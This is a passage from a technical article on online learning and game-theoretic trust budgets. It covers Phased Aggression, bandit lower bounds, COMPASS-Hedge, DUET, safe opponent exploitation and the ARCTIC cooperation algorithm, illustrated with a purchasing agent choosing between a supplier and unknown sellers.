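For example, the purchasing agent might have one supplier, one unknown seller and 10,000 rounds. For a well-tuned exponential-weights learner, $R$ is about 59, which we can round up to 64. The learner starts with 1/64 of the weight. If the seller's batches are always worth 0.75, the seller beats the supplier by 0.25 a round, so each phase lasts 512 rounds and the learner has all the weight after 3,072. By then the agent has forgone at most 768, whereas it would forgo 2,500 by buying from the supplier in all 10,000 rounds. If the seller is a fraud, the phase never changes and the agent's total loss over the 10,000 rounds is at most the value of one perfect batch.

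A turncoat does no better than the fraud. If it behaves well until the learner has taken over, the agent is at least 63 ahead of the supplier by then ($1 + 2 + \dots + 32$). The learner can lose at most 64 after that, so the agent ends at most 1 behind.

Even-Dar and colleagues also give D-Prod, an algorithm without restarts. It adds the baseline as an extra option with nearly all the starting weight. After each round it multiplies the weight of every option $i$ by $1 + \eta(g_i - g_0)$, where $g_i$ is the option's payoff, $g_0$ is the baseline's and $\eta$ is a small constant. An option therefore gains weight only when it beats the baseline, whose weight never changes.

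The regret of both algorithms exceeds $\sqrt{T}$ by a logarithmic factor, and some excess is unavoidable. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that any algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ must, on some sequence, also fall about $\sqrt{T}$ behind the average, even with two options and full information. Still, a logarithmic factor is a modest increase in regret in exchange for a loss that never grows.

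### When the agent sees only its own purchases

The answer changes under bandit feedback, where the agent sees only the results of its own purchases. In the earlier example, the seller botches its first twenty orders and delivers perfect batches afterwards. An agent with a trust budget of 10 goes back to the supplier permanently, so it never learns that the seller has improved. Its regret grows from 490 after a thousand rounds to 4,990 after ten thousand. With full information, the agent would have seen the good batches and could have returned to the seller with a small share of its order.

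The agent could make its trials last longer by spacing them further and further apart. If it made them in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the twentieth would come after round 500,000. This would work against a seller who cheats every time and then reforms for good, since a single good batch would reveal the change. It doesn't work if deliveries vary by chance.

In that case the argument behind Wu and colleagues' lower bound applies. It takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ trials to tell whether a seller is better or worse than the supplier by $\Delta$. If the seller is worse, those trials lose about $1/\Delta$ in total, so an agent that may lose only $B$ cannot run the test when $\Delta$ is much smaller than $1/B$. It has to treat a better seller like a worse one, and when the seller is better it forgoes about $1/B$ in every round, or $T/B$ in total.

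Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, proves the general result. If an algorithm's worst-case regret to one option is $B$, then its worst-case regret to some other option is at least of order

$$\frac{TK}{B},$$

where $K$ is the number of options. With two options, 10,000 rounds and constants ignored, a budget of 100 goes with a regret of 100, a budget of 10 with a regret of 1,000, and a budget of 1 with a regret of 10,000, which is everything there was to gain. A budget that stays constant as $T$ grows therefore means linear regret.

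With full information, the learner can favour one option in the same way with little extra regret to the others. Lattimore cites a 2005 result by Hutter and Poland, in which the learner gives each option $i$ a starting weight $\rho_i$ and its regret to that option is of order $\sqrt{-T\ln\rho_i}$. If the supplier gets a weight of $1 - 1/T$, the regret to the supplier is about 1. If a single seller gets the remaining $1/T$, the regret to that seller is about $\sqrt{T\ln T}$, which is only slightly more than usual.

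Lattimore calls the bandit result "elegant, but disappointing". It allows compromises, such as a budget of $T^{1/3}$ with a regret of $T^{2/3}$, and a modified bandit algorithm achieves any such combination up to constant factors if payoffs are independent draws. If an adversary chooses the payoffs, the known algorithm has an extra logarithmic factor, and the paper doesn't show whether that factor is necessary. In simulations with two options and 5,000 rounds, the target regrets were $T^{1/3} \approx 17$ for the favoured option and $T^{2/3} \approx 292$ for the other. The biased algorithm did better than an unbiased one when the favoured option was the best and clearly worse when it wasn't.

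### A baseline that already tries everything

Müller and colleagues were motivated by zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move a third of the time loses nothing on average, but also wins nothing from an opponent who always plays rock. A player using an ordinary learning algorithm would soon exploit that opponent, but might lose about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds to a clever one. The researchers wanted to limit the loss to a constant and still win in proportion to $T$ when the opponent plays badly.

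Lattimore's theorem seems to rule this out. But it protects a single option, and the safe strategy in rock-paper-scissors is a mixture. A player who follows it tries every move regularly, so safe play also reveals how well each move is doing. The general condition is coverage: the baseline picks every option with probability at least $\delta$. Under this condition, Müller and colleagues guarantee

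$$\text{baseline regret} \le 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{regret} \le \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\delta}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

Their algorithm is Phased Aggression, applied to costs, with estimates in place of the payoffs the agent doesn't see. When the agent picks an option that had probability $p$ and observes a cost $c$, it records $c/p$ for that option and 0 for all the others. For example, if it picks an option one time in ten, it multiplies each observed cost by ten. This method, called importance weighting, makes the estimates right on average.

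Importance weighting produces enormous estimates when $p$ is tiny, and these can mislead the learner. Coverage prevents this because the learner has at most half the weight until the final phase, so the baseline alone keeps every option's probability above $\delta/2$ and no estimate exceeds $2/\delta$. The learner's regret on the estimated costs is then at most $R = \sqrt{2T\ln K}/\delta$, and the gains and losses of successive phases cancel as before. Because the estimates are right on average, the agent's expected baseline regret is at most 1. The agent may lose more in a particular run, whereas the limit holds in every run of the full-information version with split orders.

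Müller and colleagues prove that any algorithm with constant regret against the baseline must have regret of order at least $\sqrt{T/\delta}$, minus a smaller term. Consider a baseline that buys from the stranger with probability $\delta$ and otherwise from the supplier. If the stranger is slightly worse than the supplier, the agent can try the stranger only a few more times than the baseline's $\delta T$, or it would fall too far behind. From $\delta T$ trials it cannot detect a difference smaller than about $1/\sqrt{\delta T}$. If the stranger is better by that much, the agent misses it and forgoes $T/\sqrt{\delta T} = \sqrt{T/\delta}$.

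With $\delta = 0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, the baseline makes about 100 trials, and the agent can miss an advantage of about 0.1 a round, or 1,000 in total. The upper bound $\sqrt{T}/\delta$ is 10,000, so it guarantees nothing yet. Müller and colleagues use a separate algorithm to close the gap between the two bounds when costs are independent draws.

They also tested the combined algorithm over 1,000 rounds of Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card poker game. It did not lose money to safe play or to an ordinary learner, while the ordinary learner lost to both safe play and the combined algorithm. Against an opponent who always bluffed with a jack, safe play won nothing. The combined algorithm played cautiously at first, then won at about the same rate as the ordinary learner, without the ordinary learner's early losses.

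### When the agent doesn't know how much learning will cost

Phased Aggression needs to be given $R$ in advance, which usually requires knowing the number of rounds. A worst-case $R$ can also make the agent far too cautious. In the earlier example, the agent waited for the seller to get 128 ahead before each change of phase, although a much smaller lead would be convincing if the seller's deliveries were steady.

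*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) removes this requirement for the full-information case. Its algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, starts with a guess of $R = 2$ and runs phases as before. If the learner's regret exceeds the guess, the algorithm at least doubles the guess, returns most of the weight to the baseline and restarts. The number of restarts grows only logarithmically with $T$, and the loss from each is limited. The baseline regret is of order $\log^2 T$ for any baseline, whatever the sellers do.

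The benefit is faster learning when conditions are easy. If payoffs are independent draws and the best option's average beats the runner-up's by $\Delta$, the regret is of order $\log^2 T/\Delta$. Against adversarial payoffs, the regret is still of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms, provided the payoffs don't depend too strongly on the agent's past choices. Hu and colleagues think the logarithms arise because the method has to guess how hard the problem is, and leave open whether a better method could avoid them. In a test on daily US stock prices from 2015 to 2024, COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to a fund that tracks the whole market and kept pace with Nvidia, the best single stock in hindsight. Ordinary versions of Hedge fell well behind both.

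*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), a later paper by the same authors, extends the approach to partial feedback. In each round, an agent picks a bundle of components and sees the loss only on the components it picked. An ordinary bandit is the special case where each bundle has one component. The paper's algorithm, DUET, runs two tests on importance-weighted estimates. If the learner's regret exceeds the current budget, DUET doubles the budget and resets the learner's weight to a small value. If the baseline has fallen behind the best bundle by more than four times the budget, DUET doubles the learner's weight.

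DUET's expected baseline regret grows as $\log T$. In an ordinary bandit with losses between 0 and 1 and $\delta = 0.01$, it is at most 48 after 10,000 rounds and 62 after a million. DUET's worst-case regret grows as $\sqrt{T/\delta}$ times logarithmic factors, so its dependence on coverage is close to the lower bound of Müller and colleagues. The table leaves out the number of options.

| Algorithm | What the agent sees | What the baseline must try | Baseline regret | Worst-case regret | Needs to know $T$ |
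|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phased Aggression | Every payoff | Nothing in particular | At most 1 | $\sqrt{T}\,\log T$ | Yes |
| Phased Aggression with importance weighting | Its own payoff | Every option | At most 1, expected | $(\sqrt{T}/\delta)\,\log T$ | Yes |
| COMPASS-Hedge | Every payoff | Nothing in particular | $\log^2 T$ | $\sqrt{T}\,\log^2 T$ | No |
| DUET | Each component it picked | Every component | $\log T$, expected | $\sqrt{T/\delta}\,\log^3 T$ | No |

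A logarithmic budget still requires coverage. Hu and colleagues prove that without coverage, an algorithm with a baseline regret of at most $B$ has a regret of at least $T/(330B)$ on some problem, unless $B$ is at least $\sqrt{T}/30$. If $B$ grows as $\log T$, the regret is at least of order $T/\log T$, which is nearly linear.

### Coverage and refusing to trust

In rock-paper-scissors, mixing provides coverage and also makes the baseline safe. When an agent is deciding whom to trust, coverage conflicts with safety. The purchasing agent's safe policy is to buy only from the supplier, so it picks strangers with probability zero. The Stag Hunt from the opening section has the same conflict, since any chance of cooperating lowers the payoff a hunter can guarantee.

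A company could get coverage by choosing a different baseline. Suppose it declares that its normal policy is to prepay the stranger in 1% of rounds, so that $\delta = 0.01$. The agent's expected loss relative to that policy is then at most 1. But if the stranger is a fraud, the policy loses 0.005 a round compared with refusing, which is 50 over 10,000 rounds and 5,000 over a million. The agent may lose that amount plus 1. Apart from the extra 1, this is the same as the percentage floor with $\alpha = 0.01$. If the baseline has to cover a hundred strangers at 0.1% each, frauds can take up to 10% of the company's safe income.

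The loss doesn't have to grow at this rate forever. Refusing is one of the fixed options in the regret bound, so the agent's loss relative to refusing is also at most about $\sqrt{T}/\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is $100\sqrt{T}$, which falls below $0.005\,T$ only after 400 million rounds, even ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound keeps growing with $T$, so it doesn't cap the total loss at a fixed amount.

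Making coverage rarer as the number of rounds increases doesn't help either. If the company sets $\delta = 20/T$, its baseline makes twenty trials on average and loses at most 10 to a fraud. The lower bound $\sqrt{T/\delta}$ is then $T/\sqrt{20}$, which is again linear in $T$.

An agent does better by budgeting its possible loss to frauds directly than by using a baseline with the same possible loss. Suppose it has 10,000 rounds and may fall 100 behind the supplier. A baseline that could lose this much to a fraud has a coverage of 0.02, which implies a regret of order 700. With a direct loss budget of 100, Lattimore's formula gives a regret of order 100. Both figures ignore constants, which can be large. Coverage limits how many trials the agent can make even with sellers who are almost as good as the supplier, while a loss budget allows many such trials because each one loses very little.

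The coverage guarantee is still useful to a company that already deals with strangers and accepts the losses. An agent that takes over its purchasing can look for better sellers while staying within 1 of current practice, on average. If current practice leaves some sellers out, the agent can run the algorithm on only the sellers the company already uses, just as Müller and colleagues left out unused moves in poker. Its benchmark is then the best of those sellers, and it learns nothing about the others.

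### Learning from deals the agent did not make

Coverage is only a means of getting observations, which an agent can also get without risking a purchase. Hu and colleagues list several settings where people learn afterwards how the alternatives would have turned out. A delivery company, for example, can find out the travel times on routes its drivers didn't take. A human moderator's verdict on a post shows which automatic filters would have judged it correctly. With complete delivery records from other buyers, the purchasing agent could use Phased Aggression or COMPASS-Hedge and keep refusal as its baseline.

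Records of occasional deliveries should also be enough. The argument of Müller and colleagues requires every option to have a known, sufficiently large chance of being observed, but an auditor can do the observing instead of the agent. Suppose an auditor reveals what every seller would have delivered in a randomly chosen 1% of rounds. The agent can divide those payoffs by 0.01 and use the results as its estimates. It would learn about as slowly as with 1% coverage, but frauds would earn nothing from the observations. If each audit costs the agent 0.01, the total over 10,000 rounds is about 1, compared with up to 50 for prepaying a stranger in 1% of rounds. The fees still grow with the number of rounds, so the total stays fixed only if somebody else pays for the audits.

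The agent gets some information from deals it already makes. DUET requires the baseline to cover every component, which is easier than covering every bundle. Suppose each order combines parts from two workshops, and the company orders from workshops 1 and 2 one time and from 2 and 3 the next. It sees the work of all three, so it can estimate the value of combining 1 and 3 without having ordered that pair. It learns nothing about a workshop it never orders from.

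References are useful only if they show how the seller would have treated this buyer. A seller can serve well-known customers properly and cheat newcomers, or behave well whenever it expects an audit. Phased Aggression would then raise the seller's share based on gains that the agent never received, and its limit on baseline regret would no longer hold.

The agent can protect itself by using the references to decide how much of each order to give the seller, and applying a separate trust budget of 10 to the batches it actually receives. If the references are accurate and the agent splits its orders according to the weights, Phased Aggression keeps it within 1 of the supplier and the budget never restricts its orders. If the references are misleading, the agent stops dealing with the seller before losing more than 10.

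## Risking only what cooperation has earned

An agent can start with a trust budget of zero, or close to it, and let the budget grow only when counterparts give it more than it could have secured alone. The idea comes from programs that play poker. Two-player poker is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), so an equilibrium strategy guarantees the security level against any opponent. A program that adjusts to a weak opponent's mistakes can win more, but a clever opponent may exploit the adjustment.

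Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, found that a program can exploit an opponent without putting its guaranteed value at risk if it stakes no more than the opponent has already given away. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

### Gifts

In rock-paper-scissors, choosing evenly at random is safe but wins nothing on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock. The agent could beat that opponent every round with paper, but paper loses to scissors, and the agent has no accumulated gains to cover that loss. An agent that must be perfectly safe can therefore never exploit an opponent in this game.

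Suppose the opponent also has a fourth move, an empty hand, which loses 1 to everything. Playing it gives the agent 1 even though the agent took no risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this a gift, meaning an opponent's strategy that is not a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. After one gift, the agent can risk playing paper for a round. If the opponent plays scissors, the agent's total returns to 0, which it was guaranteed anyway, and if the opponent plays rock, the agent has 2 to risk.

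The bookkeeping resembles the trust budgets of the earlier sections. Let $k_t$ be the gifts in hand before round $t$, starting from $k_1 = 0$, and let $v$ be the security level. The exploitability of a strategy is $v$ minus the strategy's expected payoff against the worst possible opponent, so it is exploitable trust with the security level as the baseline. In each round the agent picks a strategy $\sigma_t$ whose exploitability is at most $k_t$, sees the opponent's move $m_t$, and updates

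$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\sigma_t, m_t) - v.$$

Because the agent never stakes more than $k_t$, the balance never drops below zero. The agent's expected total after $T$ rounds is therefore at least $Tv$, even against an opponent who knows the rule.

The rule doesn't specify how to use the gifts. One of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms, Risk What You've Won in Expectation, considers the strategies whose possible losses the current gifts would cover and picks the one that does best against its model of the opponent. Another plays an equilibrium until the gifts would cover the possible loss from a full best response to the model. With either algorithm, the program has to calculate how much a strategy could lose before using it. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) considers games small enough for a solver to calculate this exactly, and its program changes strategy only between hands.

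### Winnings that are only luck

The update uses the payoff averaged over the agent's own random choice. If it used the payoff the agent happened to receive instead, the guarantee would no longer hold.

Two rounds of ordinary rock-paper-scissors show why an agent should not add lucky wins to its budget. In the first round, the agent mixes evenly, so it wins 1 with probability 1/3. Suppose it adds that win to its budget and risks it in the second round by playing paper, because it expects rock. An opponent who foresees this plays scissors and wins 1. If the agent did not win the first round, it mixes evenly again and earns 0 on average. Its expected total over the two rounds is $0 + \tfrac13 \times (-1) = -\tfrac13$, which is below the security level of 0. The total falls short because the agent risks its lucky wins without being compensated for its unlucky losses. Under the correct rule,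 the first round adds nothing to the budget, because an even mix earns 0 on average against any move.

The purchasing agent in the opening section could safely count what it actually received, because the supplier's batch was always worth 0.5 and the agent covered each trial's worst outcome in advance. In poker and rock-paper-scissors, even safe play wins and loses by chance, so a poker program that wins a large pot with strong cards may not have received a gift.

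Hidden information makes the credit harder to calculate because the agent sees only the decisions that come up in each hand. Jeary and Turrini's algorithm uses the opponent's cards, revealed after the hand, to look for the best strategy consistent with those cards and the opponent's actions. It credits the agent only with what that strategy gives away. The opponent may have planned worse mistakes in situations that didn't come up, but the agent can't count those toward the amount it may risk.

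Jeary and Turrini also describe an earlier rule that added a small allowance to the budget in every round, such as $\beta/t$ in round $t$. Over $T$ rounds, these allowances add up to about $\beta \ln T$. Their average goes to zero but their total keeps growing, so the rule is safe only in the limit as $T$ goes to infinity.

### Cooperation as an investment

In a game where both sides can gain, a counterpart may give the agent something on purpose because it expects something back, whereas a gift in poker is a mistake. The agent can therefore encourage gifts by giving first. Roman and colleagues use this approach to extend the idea of gifts to the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

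They call a strategy $\varepsilon$-safe if its expected payoff is at least $v - \varepsilon$ whatever the counterpart does. The agent's risk capital is the $\varepsilon$ it is currently willing to lose. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3/4 each and mutual defection 1/4. An agent that cooperates alone gets 0, and the counterpart who exploits it gets 1. If the agent cooperates with probability $q$ and the counterpart with probability $r$, the agent's expected payoff works out as

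$$\frac14 - \frac{q}{4} + \frac{3r}{4}.$$

Cooperating fully lowers the agent's own payoff by 1/4 and raises the counterpart's by 3/4. The security level is 1/4, and an agent that cooperates at rate $q$ risks $q/4$. It can therefore cooperate at a rate of up to $4\varepsilon$ if it has risk capital $\varepsilon$, and must defect if it has none.

Suppose the agent starts with 0.025 and spends its whole budget every round. Its partner begins by defecting and then copies the agent's previous cooperation rate.

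| Round | Agent cooperates | Partner cooperates | Payoff above 1/4 | Risk capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.025 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.075 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.075 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.225 | 0.225 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.225 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.675 | 0.675 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.425 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.925 |

From round 8 on, both cooperate fully. Over a hundred rounds the agent earns 71.9. If it had cooperated fully from the first round, it would have earned 74.25 with this partner, but a permanent defector would have left it with nothing. The cautious agent loses only 0.025 to a permanent defector, once, because it gets nothing back and has nothing more to invest. (The defector itself gains 0.075 from that first round.)

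The initial stake can be very small, since cooperation triples every two rounds. If the agent starts with 0.0025, it reaches full cooperation in round 11 instead of round 7. The agent swings between cooperating and defecting because it stakes all its capital before its partner has responded. An agent that stakes half its capital each time never has to stop cooperating altogether, but its cooperation grows by about 50% a round in the long run, compared with an average of 73% when it stakes everything.

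If the partner cooperates at only a fraction $f$ of the agent's last cooperation rate, the agent's investment changes by a factor of $3f$ every two rounds. When $f$ is below $1/3$, the risk capital shrinks and cooperation declines toward zero.

Roman and colleagues derive a faster rate. They assume that a partner's response adds at most $d$ times the agent's previous cooperation rate to the agent's payoff, and show that cooperation can grow by at most a factor

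$$\Phi = \frac{1+\sqrt{1+4C}}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{d}{P-S},$$

in each round. $P$ is the payoff of mutual defection and $S$ the payoff of cooperating alone. Here $d$ is 3/4 and $C$ is 3, so $\Phi$ is about 2.3, compared with 1.73 in the worked example. They add that an $\varepsilon$-safe policy can reach this limit if the agent's expected payoff is exactly $v$ plus the partner's contribution. But that leaves out what the agent pays for its own cooperation. Without this cost, the agent's rates would follow $q_{t+1} = q_t + 3q_{t-1}$. The cost cancels the $q_t$, which leaves $q_{t+1} = 3q_{t-1}$. Starting from 0.1, the faster rule would reach full cooperation in round 5.

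The formula still holds as an upper limit. Growth is exponential at either rate, so the number of rounds needed to reach full cooperation grows only as the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. In a long relationship, those early rounds are a small part of the total.

### ARCTIC

The worked example gives the agent a fixed spending rule. Roman and colleagues' algorithm, ARCTIC (Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation), instead lets the agent decide whether cooperating is worthwhile. The agent combines two beliefs about its counterpart. The adversarial belief, with weight $1-\varepsilon$, is that the counterpart always does whatever hurts the agent most. The cooperative belief, with weight $\varepsilon$, is that the counterpart will cooperate at least as much as it does now if the agent cooperates at some rate $x$ or higher, and no more than it does now otherwise.

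In each round the agent plays the best response to this mixture. It then updates $\varepsilon$ by adding its expected payoff minus the security level, with $\varepsilon$ capped at 1. The agent therefore becomes more willing to cooperate when its counterpart cooperates and less willing when its counterpart defects.

Other work on games uses the same kind of mixture. In a restricted Nash response, a player assumes that its opponent follows a predicted strategy with probability $p$ and that the opponent otherwise plays a best response. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that this amounts to choosing the best $\varepsilon$-safe reply to the prediction for some $\varepsilon$, and extends the approach to games that are not zero-sum or have more than two players.

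However, ARCTIC's weight does not strictly cap what the agent can lose in one round. Suppose the agent discounts each later round by a factor of 0.9 and believes that full cooperation now would move its counterpart from never cooperating to always cooperating. The future benefit is then worth about $9 \times 0.75 = 6.75$, so full cooperation is a best response once $6.75\,\varepsilon$ exceeds the immediate loss of 0.25, which happens at $\varepsilon \approx 0.037$. The counterpart could let the agent's capital grow to 0.04, defect while the agent cooperates fully, and leave it 0.21 below its security level. The damage stops there because the agent then defects until it has recovered. Roman and colleagues' safety result allows for this because it scales the possible loss by the range of payoffs, which is about ten times larger for the whole discounted game than for a single round. An agent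 that needs a strict budget should cap its cooperation at $4\varepsilon$, as in the worked example.

### What the trained agents earned

Roman and colleagues first simulated ARCTIC directly in a hundred rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. ARCTIC soon cooperated at rate $x$ with tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the partner's last move. It built up trust slowly with another ARCTIC player and hardly cooperated with a player that always defected.

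They then trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. They used $x = 0.5$ and averaged the results over three training runs. To make some partners cooperative during training, they added the agent's reward to the partner's whenever the agent had cooperated enough. The table gives ARCTIC's average score over a hundred rounds. Full mutual cooperation would earn 75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 in the Stag Hunt, and the security level is 25 in both.

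| Counterpart | Prisoner's Dilemma, initial capital 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma, initial capital 1 | Stag Hunt, initial capital 0 | Stag Hunt, initial capital 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ARCTIC agent | 34.1 | 45.4 | 27.0 | 73.4 |
| Agent trained to hold the cooperative belief | 57.8 | 56.2 | 93.5 | 94.6 |
| Ordinary learning agent | 24.8 | 24.7 | 94.3 | 95.2 |
| Adversary | 24.8 | 24.6 | 24.9 | 24.6 |

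The protection worked well. ARCTIC stayed within half a point of 25 against the adversary, while the agent trained to hold the cooperative belief earned only 9.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.3 in the Stag Hunt. An ordinary learning agent scored an almost perfect 99.5 in the Stag Hunt with other agents of its type, but 0.1 against the adversary.

Cooperation between two ARCTIC agents was much weaker than one would expect from the compounding argument. If both begin with no risk capital, neither can risk cooperating first. The partner in the worked example responded to the agent's opening investment, but here each agent waits for the other, and they can start cooperating only if one deviates from defection by chance. Roman and colleagues' direct simulations included 5% random actions. In the Stag Hunt, a counterpart's cooperation is worth only 1/2 to an agent that defects, compared with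 3/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This may partly explain why two agents with no capital did worse in the Stag Hunt, even though cooperation is easier to sustain there.

The choice of $x = 0.5$ also matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that expects its partner to be satisfied with cooperation half the time has no reason to offer more, and two agents that cooperate half the time earn 50 each. The cooperation rates calculated from the two ARCTIC agents' scores are about 18% with no initial capital and about 41% with an initial capital of 1. Their cooperation was still increasing late in the game, so longer games might have raised their average scores.

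An initial capital of 1 covers four rounds of unreturned cooperation. Against the adversary, it reduced ARCTIC's score by about 0.2 in each game. Between two ARCTIC agents, it added 11 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 46 in the Stag Hunt. Initial capital is well worth having if many of the strangers an agent meets are as cautious as it is, but it matters far less when they are ready to cooperate first.

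The purchasing agent needs an initial allowance. Buying from the supplier always earns exactly the security level of 0.5, so an agent that starts with no risk capital will never gain any. It needs at least 0.5 to buy a single prepaid batch, or less if the seller accepts partial orders.

### Better than nothing, but less than fair

An agent's risk capital grows whenever it does better than its security level, and a counterpart can allow this growth while keeping most of the benefit, a weakness Roman and colleagues acknowledge. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, if the agent always cooperates and the counterpart cooperates 40% of the time, the agent averages 0.30 a round and the counterpart averages 0.90. Mutual cooperation would have given each of them 0.75. The agent still averages 0.05 above its security level, so its capital grows and it has no reason to stop cooperating.

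A higher benchmark would help the agent recognise a bad deal, but setting one requires deciding what counts as fair. There may be several ways to cooperate that divide the gains differently, and Roman and colleagues point out that the agent would then have to distinguish a partner with a different idea of cooperation from one that is exploiting it. They leave this problem open.

ARCTIC also requires an accurate value for the security level. Suppose the true level is 0.25, but the agent estimates it at 0.20. Every round of mutual defection then adds 0.05 to its risk capital, although nobody has given it anything. After twenty such rounds, its capital reaches the maximum of 1. If the agent then loses some of that capital to a defector, the same error refills it by 0.05 a round. Over time, the agent can lose about a fifth of its safe income, like an agent under a percentage floor with $\alpha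 = 0.2$. An agent that overestimates the level may never accumulate capital, even with a helpful partner.

Jeary and Turrini deliberately accept a level lower than the true security level. Full-scale poker is too large for a program to compute an exact equilibrium, so the program starts from an approximate strategy that a perfect opponent could beat by some margin. They use that strategy's worst-case payoff as the level to protect. The program may then lose more than an exact equilibrium would, but no more than it already risked with its starting strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* similarly requires that an agent that adapts to its opponent be no more exploitable than if it had not adapted. A company could apply the same reasoning to its purchasing by working out the worst result its existing policy could produce and requiring the agent to do no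 worse.

### Acting on a belief that may be wrong

ARCTIC learns to trust a counterpart only by dealing with it. An agent may also have a prediction about the counterpart before the first deal, for example from other buyers' ratings. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) examines how much an agent can gain from such a prediction without losing too much if it is wrong.

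Their simplest case is matching pennies. Each player chooses heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Choosing at random guarantees an average of 0. Suppose the agent receives a tip that its opponent will play heads. If it follows the tip with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise chooses at random, it earns $\lambda$ on average when the tip is right and $-\lambda$ when it is wrong.

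Li and colleagues compare both results with the payoff of 1 that a perfectly informed player would earn. The agent falls short by $1-\lambda$ if the tip is right, which they call the missed opportunity, and by $1+\lambda$ if it is wrong, which they call the risk. These shortfalls always add up to 2.

No other strategy does better. To fall short of the best payoff by at most $1-\lambda$ when the tip says heads and is right, the agent has to play heads with a probability of at least $(1+\lambda)/2$. The agent can't tell in advance whether the tip is right, so it plays heads with the same probability when the opponent plays tails, and then it earns at most $-\lambda$.

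Even an agent that ignores the tip has a high risk by this measure. Its risk is 1, although it loses nothing relative to its security level, because the measure includes the winnings it could have had. The relevant figure for a trust budget is $\lambda$, the agent's exploitable trust. Li and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for other games, in which the risk also depends on how much the counterpart's possible strategies differ. They extend it to games that unfold over time and test it in a simulation of rangers protecting elephants from poachers.

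Repeated dealings ease the trade-off, because an agent can risk what it gained from earlier good tips. With an initial risk capital of 0.1, it follows the first tip with $\lambda = 0.1$. If the tips keep being right, the agent's capital rises to 0.2, then to 0.4 and 0.8, and in the fifth round it can follow the tip completely. If the tips prove false at any stage, the agent ends no more than 0.1 below its security level on average.

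In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini propose a method for games where both sides can gain. The agent's confidence in a prediction determines how strongly it responds, and a separate safety margin limits its worst-case loss. A purchasing agent could base its confidence on a seller's ratings, while the company sets the margin.

### Paying for information

An agent can also use its allowance to test whether a belief is true. This is hard in poker because a player who folds gives up the hand without showing any cards, so records of hands that reached a showdown never contain a fold. A program that estimated folding rates from those records would put them at zero, and more data would only increase the confidence in that estimate. A purchasing agent makes a similar mistake if it rates sellers only on completed deliveries, because those ratings leave out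 the orders that sellers cancelled.

In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026), the program plays some hands so that every hand the opponent doesn't fold reaches a showdown. The program can then work out the folds by subtraction. If the opponent is dealt a strong card in 50% of all hands and continues with a strong card in 30% of all hands, it must have folded a strong card in the remaining 20%.

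If the program's starting strategy guarantees $v_{\text{ref}}$ per hand, every probe must guarantee at least $v_{\text{ref}} - \rho$, where $\rho$ is the permitted slack. This guarantee holds in expectation against any opponent, including one that adapts to the probes. The estimates are less robust because they are reliable only if the opponent's strategy stays fixed while the program collects data.

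Guo calculates how often a safe probe can reach the situation the program needs to observe. If a safe strategy already reaches it, the program can learn without giving up any of its guarantee. If none does, the frequency at first rises in proportion to the slack, so halving the slack doubles the number of hands the program needs. Since $\rho$ is an allowance per hand, the total loss the program may risk for an estimate of a given accuracy stays about the same. Halving the error of the estimate takes about four times as many hands and so four times the total allowance.

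In one test, the program faced an opponent that folded too often in the last betting round. With a million hands of data, the program could guarantee a gain of 0.692 against that opponent by probing, compared with 0.485 by collecting only public actions. In another test on a smaller game, the program found a hidden weakness in all 30 simulated runs and raised no false alarms in the control runs.

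### Starting small

Economists have studied how the size of the stakes changes a counterpart's reasons to cheat, which the loss guarantees don't address. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) models two partners who don't know each other's motives. Each may want a lasting relationship or prefer to betray the other for a quick gain, and they can vary the stakes over time. If the stakes start small enough, two partners who both want to cooperate can do so even if each initially thinks the other is probably a cheat.

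A small first order limits the loss and can expose a cheat early if later orders don't grow too quickly. Suppose a dishonest seller receives 1 for a batch that would cost 0.6 to make, and has an even chance of going out of business before the next round. Cheating now earns the seller 1 per batch ordered. Delivering now and cheating in the next round earns $0.4 + 0.5g$ on average, where $g$ is the factor by which the order grows. Cheating at once is more profitable if $g$ is below 1.2, so an agent that raises its orders by less than 20% a round will discover the seller's dishonesty while the orders are small.

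In the worked Prisoner's Dilemma example, cooperation grew by an average of 73% a round. If orders grew that fast, the seller would have a good reason to wait for a larger order before cheating. The agent's risk capital would still limit its loss relative to its security level, but the seller could take everything the agent had gained from the relationship. Any budget that counts past gains has this problem.

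A seller with better prospects, such as a 90% chance of still being in business in the next round, prefers to deliver now even if its orders don't grow. If it expects the same orders to continue, it earns an expected total of 4 per batch by delivering honestly every time, compared with 1 if it cheats and loses the customer. A slow start then reveals little about the seller's character, but the agent has less need to know it.

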